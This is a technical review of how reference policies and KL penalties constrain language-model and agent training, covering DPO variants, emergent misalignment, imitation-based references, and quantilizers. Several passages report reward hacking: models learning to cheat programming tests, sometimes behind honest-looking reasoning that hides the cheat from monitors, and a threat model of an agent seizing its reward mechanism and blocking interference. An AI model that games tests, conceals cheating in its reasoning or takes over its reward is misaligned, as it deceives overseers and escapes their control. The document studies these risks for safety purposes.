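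The change also means that the loss no longer corresponds to the KL-regularized objective. Suppose answer A is better than B and B is better than C, with reference margins of −3 for A over B and +2 for B over C, and therefore −1 for A over C. After the change, the margins are 0, 2 and 0. No policy can have these margins, because the margin for A over C must equal the sum of the other two. The new loss therefore doesn't correspond to any single reference policy, and the formula for π* no longer describes the policy that training produces.

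When only this term changed, on Llama-3-8B, the policy ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, up from 55.9%. Answers from Hybrid-DPO beat those from DPO 55.9% of the time. The headline result is an average relative gain of 41.2% over DPO across three benchmark scores and two model families, each with a base and an instruction-tuned starting point. Individual gains ranged from 11% to 76%, and the largest came where DPO had scored only 7.9.

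That larger result includes two additions to the method: a reference model from the same family that had already been through preference training, and a fixed extra margin by which the better answer must win. In the Llama-3 tests, the method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points with both additions and 4.7 without them. The additions therefore account for nearly half of the gain, and the better reference contributed more than the extra margin. The search for the DPO baseline's β also covered only two values, 0.1 and 0.01, although the results from 2024 suggest that the choice matters a good deal.

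Hybrid-DPO relies on the labels being right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the reference correctly ranks the other answer higher, their loss pushes harder toward the wrong answer than DPO, where the reference usefully limits that push.

### Training without a reference

Liu and colleagues got worse results than DPO on Mistral when they dropped the reference altogether, as one might if it misranks close to half of the pairs. They simply deleted π_ref from the implicit reward and kept the rest of the loss, which they prove is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The best score was 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and the average answer length rose from 205 before training to 745, about twice the length under DPO. They also tried using the probability of the answer without the question as the reference. This scored 13.63 and kept the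 average length to 389, so even a reference that ignores the question prevented most of the growth in length.

Successful methods without a reference put something else in its place. In SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), the reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and the better answer has to win by a target margin γ:

loss = −log σ( (β / length of better) · log π(better) − (β / length of worse) · log π(worse) − γ )

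Averaging the log-probability over tokens reduces the effect of answer length, which a reference model would otherwise do. For example, a 100-token answer with a log-probability of −80 is far more probable than a 300-token answer with −210, but the longer one scores higher per token, at −0.7 against −0.8. Without averaging, extra length would lower an answer's score, and training would have to overcome that penalty. With a reference, much of this effect cancels, because a long answer is improbable under both the trained model and the reference.

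ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) instead combines ordinary supervised training on the better answer with a term that compares the odds of the better and worse answers. Raheja and Pochhi list the supervised term as its regularizer. This term keeps the model close to a set of good answers rather than to another model, as DPO does. It also prevents the better answer from losing probability along with the worse one.

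The benchmark comparisons depend heavily on how well the DPO baseline was tuned. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval2, above the 13.42 of an earlier DPO model at β = 0.1 but below the 16.25 that Liu and colleagues reached at β = 0.01. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO beat DPO by 3 to 6 points on the length-corrected score in all four main settings. On a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, SimPO led by 1.7 points with the length correction but trailed by 2.8 without it, and it also trailed on Arena-Hard, a second benchmark.

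With all of these methods, the trained model still depends on the model it started from. Yuan and colleagues trained for one pass over the data at a very low learning rate, which limits how far a model can move from its starting point even without a distance penalty in the loss.

### Moving the reference or dropping the penalty

Developers can also keep a reference but update it during training to follow the policy, as trust-region DPO does. In the 20-to-1 example, replacing the reference with the current policy changes Δ_ref from −3 to −1, so the policy's lead over the reference shrinks from 2 to zero and the pair's weight returns to 0.5. Training can then continue until the policy gives the better answer the higher probability. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, trust-region DPO beat ordinary DPO on the length-corrected score in all four main settings, with gains ranging from 1.4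 points on an instruction-tuned Mistral to 7.5 on a Llama-3 base model.

Like any reset, such an update weakens the influence of the version that developers originally trusted. If the policy has already learned to exploit its reward, the next reference contains the exploit, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it. Developers could not tell from a higher benchmark score that this had happened.

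In 2026, the use of a reference model depends on the kind of reward. A fixed reference is still the norm for training on preferences, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) names InstructGPT and Claude among the systems kept close to their initial supervised model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a sum or runs code, the penalty for moving away from a reference is often absent. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls the penalty optional and writes the objective as expected reward alone.

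There are reasonable grounds for leaving it out. A program that checks answers should have fewer errors for the policy to exploit than a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning also tends to keep the policy near its starting point, even without an explicit constraint. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, training on a model's own samples favours those with a small KL divergence from the original. They also found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot of its old tasks.

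The penalty can also hurt performance on the task being trained. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% at β = 0.1 and to 78% at β = 0.3. At β = 1 it fell to 61%.

But models can still exploit checkable rewards. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained models on programming problems with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, and deliberately left three ways to cheat the tests. In one set of runs, they used no KL penalty, described the cheats only in documents from the models' earlier training, and gave no hint in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat reliably, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

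### Experiments that measure harm

Nearly all the scores so far come from a language model judging answers to ordinary instructions. A model can improve on such a test while becoming more likely to help with a crime. Fewer experiments measure harm, and the main ones from 2025 and 2026 vary the strength of the penalty or the training method, normally using the model from which training started as the reference.

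Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful requests. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning raised it by 25. The results by model are more informative about the reference than these averages. They show the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets:

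| Starting model | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% or 38.0%, depending on the algorithm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% (mathematics), 14.9% (code) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% |

Models that gave more harmful answers before training also tended to give more afterwards, as expected if the reference's behavior, good or bad, carries over to the trained model. But the starting point and the reference change together from row to row, so the results can't separate their effects. The improvement on this set also comes entirely from the mathematics model, which had the most room to improve. Every other model got slightly worse, though the largest model's rise of almost 6 points in harmful answers is too big to be sampling noise.

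Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. At the KL-regularized optimum, safety changes by:

change in safety = Cov( s, exp(g/β) ) / E[ exp(g/β) ]

Here, s is the chance that a line of reasoning leads to a safe answer, g is the chance that it leads to a correct one, and the covariance and average are taken under the reference. The change is zero if safety and correctness are independent, and otherwise is at most the square root of the χ² divergence between the trained policy and the reference.

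That second result guarantees little for the training they describe, in which β was 0.001 or less. With a penalty this small, the optimal policy gives almost only correct answers. If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the χ² divergence is about 4 and the limit on the change in safety is 2, but safety runs from 0 to 1, so it could never change by more than 1 anyway. The theory also treats each prompt separately, while the worry is that training on mathematics will change answers to harmful requests that aren't in the training data. The experiments compare algorithms, model sizes and tasks, but not runs with and without the penalty, so reinforcement learning's tendency to stay near its starting point might explain the results just as well.

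Kaczér and colleagues did make that comparison, though mostly in supervised training. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer begins to behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful examples from four fields (code, law, medicine and security) and penalized KL divergence from the original model, which they presumed to be aligned. A judge model then rated answers to questions unrelated to the training.

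At a penalty weight of 0.1, the share of misaligned answers to general questions fell by 90 to 92% in each field. In the legal runs, for example, it fell from 25.3% to 2.2%. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the share fell by 86 to 100%. The penalty compared the two models only on the training examples, so the objective did not require the general answers to stay near the reference, but they largely did.

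The medical runs show how the effect depends on the weight. The right-hand column gives a measure of the behaviour in the training data. Kaczér and colleagues use this measure to tell whether a customer could still teach the model something new.

| Penalty weight | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
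| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

No weight in the table removes the general misalignment while preserving the narrow behavior the model was trained on. The insecure-code runs came closer, since a weight of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and hardly reduced the insecure code.

The penalty restrains harmless departures from the reference as well as harmful ones. In a test with harmless data, the researchers trained the model on algebra with swapped symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the changed rules from 0 or 1% to between 30 and 38%, but with the penalty, accuracy did not improve. The penalty did not hinder learning in every test, since the penalized model did slightly better than the ordinary one on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen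 little of.

A more selective method did at least as well. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of extra harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. General misalignment fell by 94%, and the model still learned the algebra. This method also depends on an aligned reference, but it uses the reference to select data and does not change the training objective. The protection from a KL penalty may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that a little further training without the penalty brings the general misalignment back.

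The weight on a KL penalty can also change during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. It applies a KL penalty that weakens as training goes on, and tests how the penalty's timing and strength affect the tradeoff between learning the task and suppressing the trait.

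In reinforcement learning the evidence for a protective effect is weaker. Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, told four models about the ways to cheat and instructed them not to use them. They trained with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and every model learned to cheat at most of these settings. The size of the reward makes this unsurprising. Passing the tests was worth 4 points, so in the plain KL-regularized objective at β = 0.02, cheating pays as long as it costs less than 200 units of KL divergence. (GRPO and its relatives rescale rewards, so the real threshold will differ.)

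In a wider set of runs on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, a smaller β led to faster cheating and to some misalignment on unrelated tests. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such pattern, with an average misalignment rate of 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02.

In two comparisons, models trained with the penalty at β = 0.02 more often wrote out an honest attempt to solve the problem and then cheated in the final code. Golechha and colleagues suspect that cheating without mentioning it reflects memorization. The form of the penalty suggests another cause. A cheat can be as short as one command that ends the program before the tests run, whereas reasoning openly about cheating would replace many tokens of the honest-looking reasoning that is likely under the reference. The way to earn the reward with the smallest penalty may therefore be to keep that reasoning and change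 only the end. The researchers make no firm claim because they ran each comparison only once. If the effect is real, choosing a reference for its honest reasoning could make cheating harder to detect by reading the trained model's reasoning.

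## References that only imitate the policy one trusts

The reference policies in these experiments were language models, mostly earlier versions of the model in training. Cohen and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) argue that a KL penalty can lose its protection when the reference policy is such a model instead of the people whom designers trust, even if the model predicts those people as well as the evidence allows.

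### Close to the model, far from the people

Let τ be the trusted policy, π_ref the model that imitates it, and π the agent. Imitation training makes KL(τ ‖ π_ref) small, and the KL penalty keeps KL(π ‖ π_ref) small. Designers want KL(π ‖ τ) to be small as well. But unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so KL(π ‖ τ) can be large even when the other two divergences are small.

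Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin. The trusted coin always lands tails. The model of it lands heads, say, once in 200 tosses, and the agent copies the model exactly. Then:

KL(agent ‖ model) = 0

KL(trusted ‖ model) = −ln(0.995) ≈ 0.005

KL(agent ‖ trusted) = ∞

Making heads even rarer can bring the second value arbitrarily close to zero, but the third stays infinite because the trusted coin never lands heads.

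The trouble comes from the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. An imitator learns from a record of what people did, which can only be used to measure how much probability the imitator gives to those actions. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) likewise notes that expert demonstrations let a program calculate KL(expert ‖ policy) but not KL(policy ‖ expert), which requires the expert's own probabilities.

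The two errors are also penalized very differently. If the model gives probability δ to something people never do, its training loss rises by only about δ. An agent that always does that thing has a KL divergence of ln(1/δ) from the model. With δ at one in a million, the model's loss rises by a millionth of a nat (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), too little to detect in any training run, while the agent's KL divergence is 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1, an extra 1.4 units of reward would offset the resulting penalty.

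### Why an ideal imitator leaves room for an optimizer

Cohen and colleagues' first theorem gives a reason to doubt that a better model would have less of this stray probability. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction, written ξ, which considers every computer program that might be producing people's actions. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more, and programs that predict the recorded actions well gain weight. No computer can run this procedure in full, but it serves as a formal model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

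A program could imitate people until some event E first happens, and then do something else. Before E, it makes the same predictions as a program that always imitates people, so no data from before E can count against it. An open-minded imitator must therefore leave it some weight.

An altered program's starting weight depends on how simple the change of behaviour is. Simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. If the change takes 20 extra bits of code, the altered program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. An elaborate change might take thousands of bits.

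The next premise is that nearly optimal behaviour is simple in this sense. A short program can search for whatever actions maximize a score, even though the actions may be intricate, and a score that adds up rewards takes very little code. The instruction "copy people until E, then maximize reward" is therefore short.

Finally, an optimizer can amplify the small probability that the imitator starts maximizing reward. The imitator would hardly ever do this when sampled, but an agent that earns reward this way can do it with certainty and incur a fixed KL penalty.

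The theorem puts a number on that price. For any value v below the best attainable, once E has happened for the first time there is a policy π that scores above v and satisfies:

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

U is the utility function that the agent maximizes and h is the history so far. The third term is the length of a number that determines when the search stops. Since v can be any value below the best, one can choose it to keep this number short. The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions.

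In the proof, every program in the imitator's collection has an altered version, also in the collection, that switches to the near-optimal policy after E. Each altered version is at most Δ bits longer, so it has at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight, and it keeps that share until E happens. At that moment, programs with at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight predict the optimizer's actions. The density ratio of optimizer to imitator therefore never exceeds 2^Δ, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits.

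This limit covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, however long. If Δ were 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, an agent that went on to write a million tokens would average at most about 0.0007 nats per token. The agent can also save its whole KL allowance for later by behaving exactly like the reference until E happens.

The same reasoning explains why ξ imitates people so well. If the program behind people's behaviour starts with weight w, ξ gives people's actions at least a fraction w of their true probability, so KL(people ‖ ξ) is at most log(1/w). ξ imitates well because it rules nothing out, but this also leaves the optimizer room to act in ways people wouldn't.

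This is a problem only if near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward and stops people from interfering. They assume that only unsafe strategies of this kind secure near-maximal reward permanently, and that the agent is clever enough to find one. They prove that total variation distance, another common measure, does worse than KL even with a perfect reference, and they do not attribute the problem to KL itself.

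### Why more data barely helps

The number of human actions in the training record does not appear in Δ. More data can help only by increasing K(E), because simple events stop being new once they have happened. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to a person last month with the simplest new thing in that person's second month of life. The recent one takes longer to describe, because an infant is constantly encountering simple things for the first time.

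They prove that this improvement is very slow. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, so it is eventually smaller than even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. The proof uses events of the form "it is now step T", which cannot have happened before step T. Some very large values of T have very short descriptions. For example, a trillion can be written as 10¹², while most numbers of around ten digits, though smaller, have no comparably short description.

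The proof allows the simple event to occur at any later time, which weakens the result for an agent with a limited lifetime. After step 10¹², the next equally simple number may be very far off. Cohen and colleagues also make a practical comparison that doesn't depend on step numbers. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still meet new road conditions all the time.

### A teacher who stops answering

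Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in a real model by training an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a 2023 language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive the reply sounded. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

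Mixtral also served as the reference. The researchers first tried the usual per-token penalty, but once the agent found a strategy with high reward, the penalty hardly mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They then built a hard limit into the agent's network, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does once in about 22,000 episodes, and a budget of 20 nats raises this to one in 485 million.

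The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silence takes few tokens, so more replies fit into an episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish a pattern of mutual silence. The reference then predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it used nearly all of that budget in the same way.

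GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The less optimized teacher won most comparisons:

| Less optimized teacher | More optimized teacher | Less optimized judged better | Less optimized judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral | 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Untrained Mixtral | 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats | 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the episode length while keeping the total budget fixed halved the divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because a larger part of the episode came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence of an episode, not the average per token.

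Nobody could measure how far the agent was from real people, because the probabilities of what people would do are unknown, so the researchers argue indirectly. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If such conversations are rarer than that, an agent within 10 nats of the model was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model learned from. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has data on the cases where the two distances differ.

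The experiment did not test the premise that nearly optimal behaviour is simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Silence was probably the best strategy, but that is not why it was simple. The theorem needs the imitator to give weight to the general idea of maximizing reward, whatever actions that requires. A model that readily continues a run of blank lines may give no noticeable weight to that idea. The researchers say that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure. The experiment does support the other steps, since the agent found a simple behaviour that had a little probability under the reference, and a modest budget was enough to make it permanent.

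### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to replace the reference with an imitator that underestimates every probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed it for learning from a demonstrator in a world that never restarts, where a mistake can't be undone. It keeps a set of the most credible models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more credible models, so a smaller α admits more of them. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it:

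π_α(a) = the minimum of ν(a) over all models ν in the set

These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, three credible models of human drivers might disagree about the on-ramp:

| | Merge | Stop | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.01 | |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Model C | 1.00 | 0 | |
| Imitator | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

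Averaging the models would give stopping a positive probability, which an optimizer could then amplify. The cautious imitator gives stopping zero probability because, under one credible model, people never stop there.

If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator's probability for every action is at most the demonstrator's. The guarantee takes one line from there. Since π_α(a) ≤ τ(a), the ratio π(a)/π_α(a) is at least π(a)/τ(a), and therefore:

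KL(π ‖ π_α) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ)

Any agent within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the people it imitates. An agent with finite divergence from those people never does anything they never do. The true model stays in the set of models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight, so α has to be well below w. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

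This approach requires people to stay available. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum over all steps is finite. Questions must therefore become rarer, but they need not stop. For instance, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and would never stop asking.

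They also ran a small simulation in which the imitator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the human agent. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, which is about 4% of the requests, and no client quit. The proven bound is far looser, since it allows the sum of cubes to reach about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all models start with equal weight. The simulation is therefore better evidence than the theorem is that the number of questions can be manageable, but it was set up so that the true model was one of the half million.

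That condition will be hard to meet for real people, since any program only approximates them. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w, and the designers have no general method for estimating it. No one knows how to build a practical version for language models, and Cohen and colleagues could not test one as a reference. They think a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but hesitate to recommend it where errors could be catastrophic.

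The approach may also rule out much of what people want from advanced AI. A person can recognize a correct proof or an effective drug without being able to think of the steps that led to it, and a penalty for departing from human behaviour discourages unfamiliar steps along with dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to offer a way to achieve somewhat better than human performance without catastrophe.

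### Deferring, abstaining and agreeing

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 develop the idea that a system should hold back when it lacks evidence. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give their agent a way to judge how similar two situations are, and it asks a mentor when it has seen nothing similar before. They prove that its average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of questions both go to zero over time, even if some errors are permanent. The shortfall shrinks slowly when situations vary along many dimensions. With ten dimensions, a thousand times more experience lowers the bound on the average shortfall by only about 27%, ignoring constants.

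Asking a mentor for help may be impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that abstains in unfamiliar cases instead of asking. Abstaining works where doing nothing is safe.

The most direct follow-up, co-written by one of the original researchers, is *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026). Its agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 but allows for the possibility of a very large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose. Whenever the value it predicts drops below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing policy never triggers an event of a simple, decidable kind before a mentor has. This answers the worry about simple behaviour in new situations without relying on closeness to a model of people, but it depends entirely on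 the mentors being safe.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that developers can already run. The developer takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method draws an answer from one model at random, then accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that answer, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it abstains. The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

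In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources secretly encoded a card number in its pictures. The method never released such a picture. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4. The test was easy because that source gave its own picture a probability of one and the other sources gave it a probability of almost zero.

Long text is harder because even harmless language models may give the same answer very different probabilities, and then the method mostly abstains. Agreement among models also can't remove a fault they share. If three imitators each give silence a probability of 1 in 22,000, the minimum of their probabilities is also 1 in 22,000. The cautious imitator avoids this because it compares definite hypotheses about people, and at least one of them rules the behaviour out. Each language model has already blended many hypotheses into one hedged prediction.

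### A cloned reference that is too sure of itself

Researchers in robot control have raised the opposite complaint. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied references that a neural network learns by imitating an expert. In each state s, the network outputs a bell curve over possible movements, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The variance should rise away from the demonstrations to reflect greater uncertainty, but Rudner and colleagues found that it fell nearly to zero, and fell further as training went on. Imitation training only measures the fit at recorded states, so it doesn't prevent low variance elsewhere.

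The harm follows from the formula for the bell curve. The logarithm of the reference's density at action a, and its slope, are:

ln π_ref(a) = −(a − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²) − ln σ₀ − constant

slope = −(a − μ₀) / σ₀²

The KL penalty contains this logarithm, so each training step pulls the agent toward μ₀ with a force proportional to 1/σ₀². If the agent's action is 0.1 away from the mean, the slope is 10 at a variance of 0.01 and 100 at a variance of 0.001, while the pull from the reward stays the same. The agent is therefore pulled hardest toward μ₀ where no data supports that value.

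To check that the variance was the cause, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference policy's mean at one that achieves 60% of the best performance and changed only the variance. In simulated walking and running tasks, smaller variances made the penalty and the gradients explode, and the agent learned slowly or not at all. With variances below 0.001, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

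Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a model that keeps the demonstrations and judges each new state by its similarity to them. In the simplest case, with one noise-free demonstration at state s₁ and a similarity k that runs from 1 for identical states to 0 for unrelated ones:

σ₀²(s) = 1 − k(s, s₁)²

The variance is zero at a demonstration and rises to one far from it, so the penalty keeps the agent close to the expert near the demonstrations and leaves it largely free elsewhere.

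The researchers tried this on three walking and running tasks, with 15 demonstrations each, and on two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, with 25 each. The hand had to turn a pen or open a door, with a reward only for success. The new reference beat all the methods they compared it with on the walking and running tasks, and matched or beat them on the hand tasks. With it, the hand opened the door 90% of the time after 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the previous leading method, needed four times as many.

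In the most telling comparison, every reference had the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time by itself. With variances from neural networks, the trained agent succeeded at most 20% of the time, so a bad variance made it much worse than the reference it was supposed to improve on. With the Gaussian-process variance, it succeeded almost every time. Averaging several networks or setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 didn't solve the problem, because the variance still didn't rise where data was missing.

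The remedy needs more computing time as demonstrations accumulate. On one running task, it lengthened a round of training from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 data points, and to 47 with 15,000. But it may not need many demonstrations, since one worked as well as fifteen on that task. These were small simulated problems, with far less data than a language model is trained on.

A milder version of the problem appears when the reference policy was learned in a different setting from the one where it is applied. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts simulated drivers from Boston to Singapore, with a KL penalty for diverging from the Boston policy. A stronger penalty made the driving more realistic but less successful, because it limited how far the drivers could adapt to Singapore's roads. At every penalty strength compared, the adapted drivers still did much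 better than drivers with no adaptation.

### Too much probability or too little

The two research groups recommend opposite changes to a reference in unfamiliar states:

| | Cohen and colleagues | Rudner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the reference does without data | Leaves some probability on many simple behaviours | Puts nearly all probability on one guess |
| Effect of the KL penalty | Too weak against simple, inhuman behaviour | Too strong, toward a poor action |
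| Remedy | Lower the probabilities and ask people | Widen the distribution and let the agent explore |

An overconfident reference may concentrate on a single action that no expert would take, so an agent that stays close to it can still be far from the expert. Narrowing a reference helps only if the remaining probability is on actions people really take.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, argue most explicitly for breadth. They want a cloned policy to give every action at least some fixed fraction of the demonstrator's probability, so that later training can find any action the demonstrator might take. The cautious imitator, by contrast, must never give an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning can fail to cover the demonstrator's actions when data is scarce. Their method spreads probability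 more widely where demonstrations are scarce, and in simulated and real robot tasks it made later reinforcement learning more effective without making the cloned policy worse.

It can be risky to give an action the demonstrator never took zero probability, and also to give it a positive one. Suppose a demonstrator faced the same choice between two actions ten times and never took the second. Ordinary cloning gives the second action a probability of zero. But a demonstrator who takes it 10% of the time would produce the same record in 35% of cases, so cloning may keep the agent from ever trying a useful action. A Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior gives the action a probability of 1 in 12. If the demonstrator avoids the action because it is disastrous, the agent can then always take it with a KL penalty of 2.5 nats.

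The record alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is better, so something else has to determine what the agent does there. Rudner and colleagues use the reward, which is sensible when the agent is rewarded for opening a door and can try again if it fails. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is flawed and that some mistakes are permanent, so they leave the decision to a person.

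## Quantilizers and their base distribution

Under a KL penalty, an agent can take an action its reference almost never takes if the reward is high enough. A quantilizer instead has a fixed limit on how often it takes any action. With q = 0.1, it takes no action more than ten times as often as the base distribution does, whatever the reward.

### The 1/q bound

A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the probability mass under its base distribution γ, and divides each kept action's base probability by q. The last action usually fits only partly within that fraction, so it gets the remaining probability.

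Suppose γ describes what people do when a school asks them to raise money, and the proxy reward is the amount raised:

| Action | Amount raised | Probability under γ | Probability with q = 0.1 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the school's piano | $3,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Organize a sponsored run | $900 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Write to local firms | $400 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold a bake sale | $200 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

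A maximizer would sell the piano every time. The quantilizer sells it half the time because one person in twenty would have sold it anyway, and half the time is still too often.

No density ratio can exceed 1/q, and the bound on harm follows in one line. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out, and assume it is never negative. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then:

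E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = E_γ[c] / q

Designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. They only need to know that the average harm under γ is small.

When the cost is unknown, no other rule with the same guarantee does better, as MIRI notes in its announcement. Suppose a strategy P must keep its expected cost within 1/q times that of γ for every possible cost function. One such function assigns a cost to only one action, a, so P must satisfy P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. The same cap applies to every action, since a could be any of them. P therefore earns the most proxy reward by giving actions their maximum allowed probability, starting with the highest-reward action and continuing until the total reaches 1, as a quantilizer does. Designers who know more about the harm can do better, for example by forbidding the sale of property if that is the only danger.

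Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the bound into a guarantee on true reward. If the average hidden cost under γ is at most k, the quantilizer's true reward is on average at least its proxy reward minus k/q. For example, if proxy rewards under γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guaranteed amount is:

1 − q/2 − k/q

With k = 0.02, copying γ exactly (q = 1) guarantees 0.48. The best possible guarantee is 0.80, at q = 0.2, and at q = 0.01 the guarantee falls to −1.0. The best q in this example is √(2k), but designers rarely know k. *Embedded Agency* compares the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

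### When the base distribution is wrong

The bound compares the quantilizer with γ, but designers care about the trusted policy τ that γ is meant to represent. If γ gives no action more than M times its probability under τ, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q ≤ M · τ(a)/q, and so:

E_Q[c] ≤ (M/q) · E_τ[c]

A base that overstates some actions fivefold turns a factor of 100 into 500.

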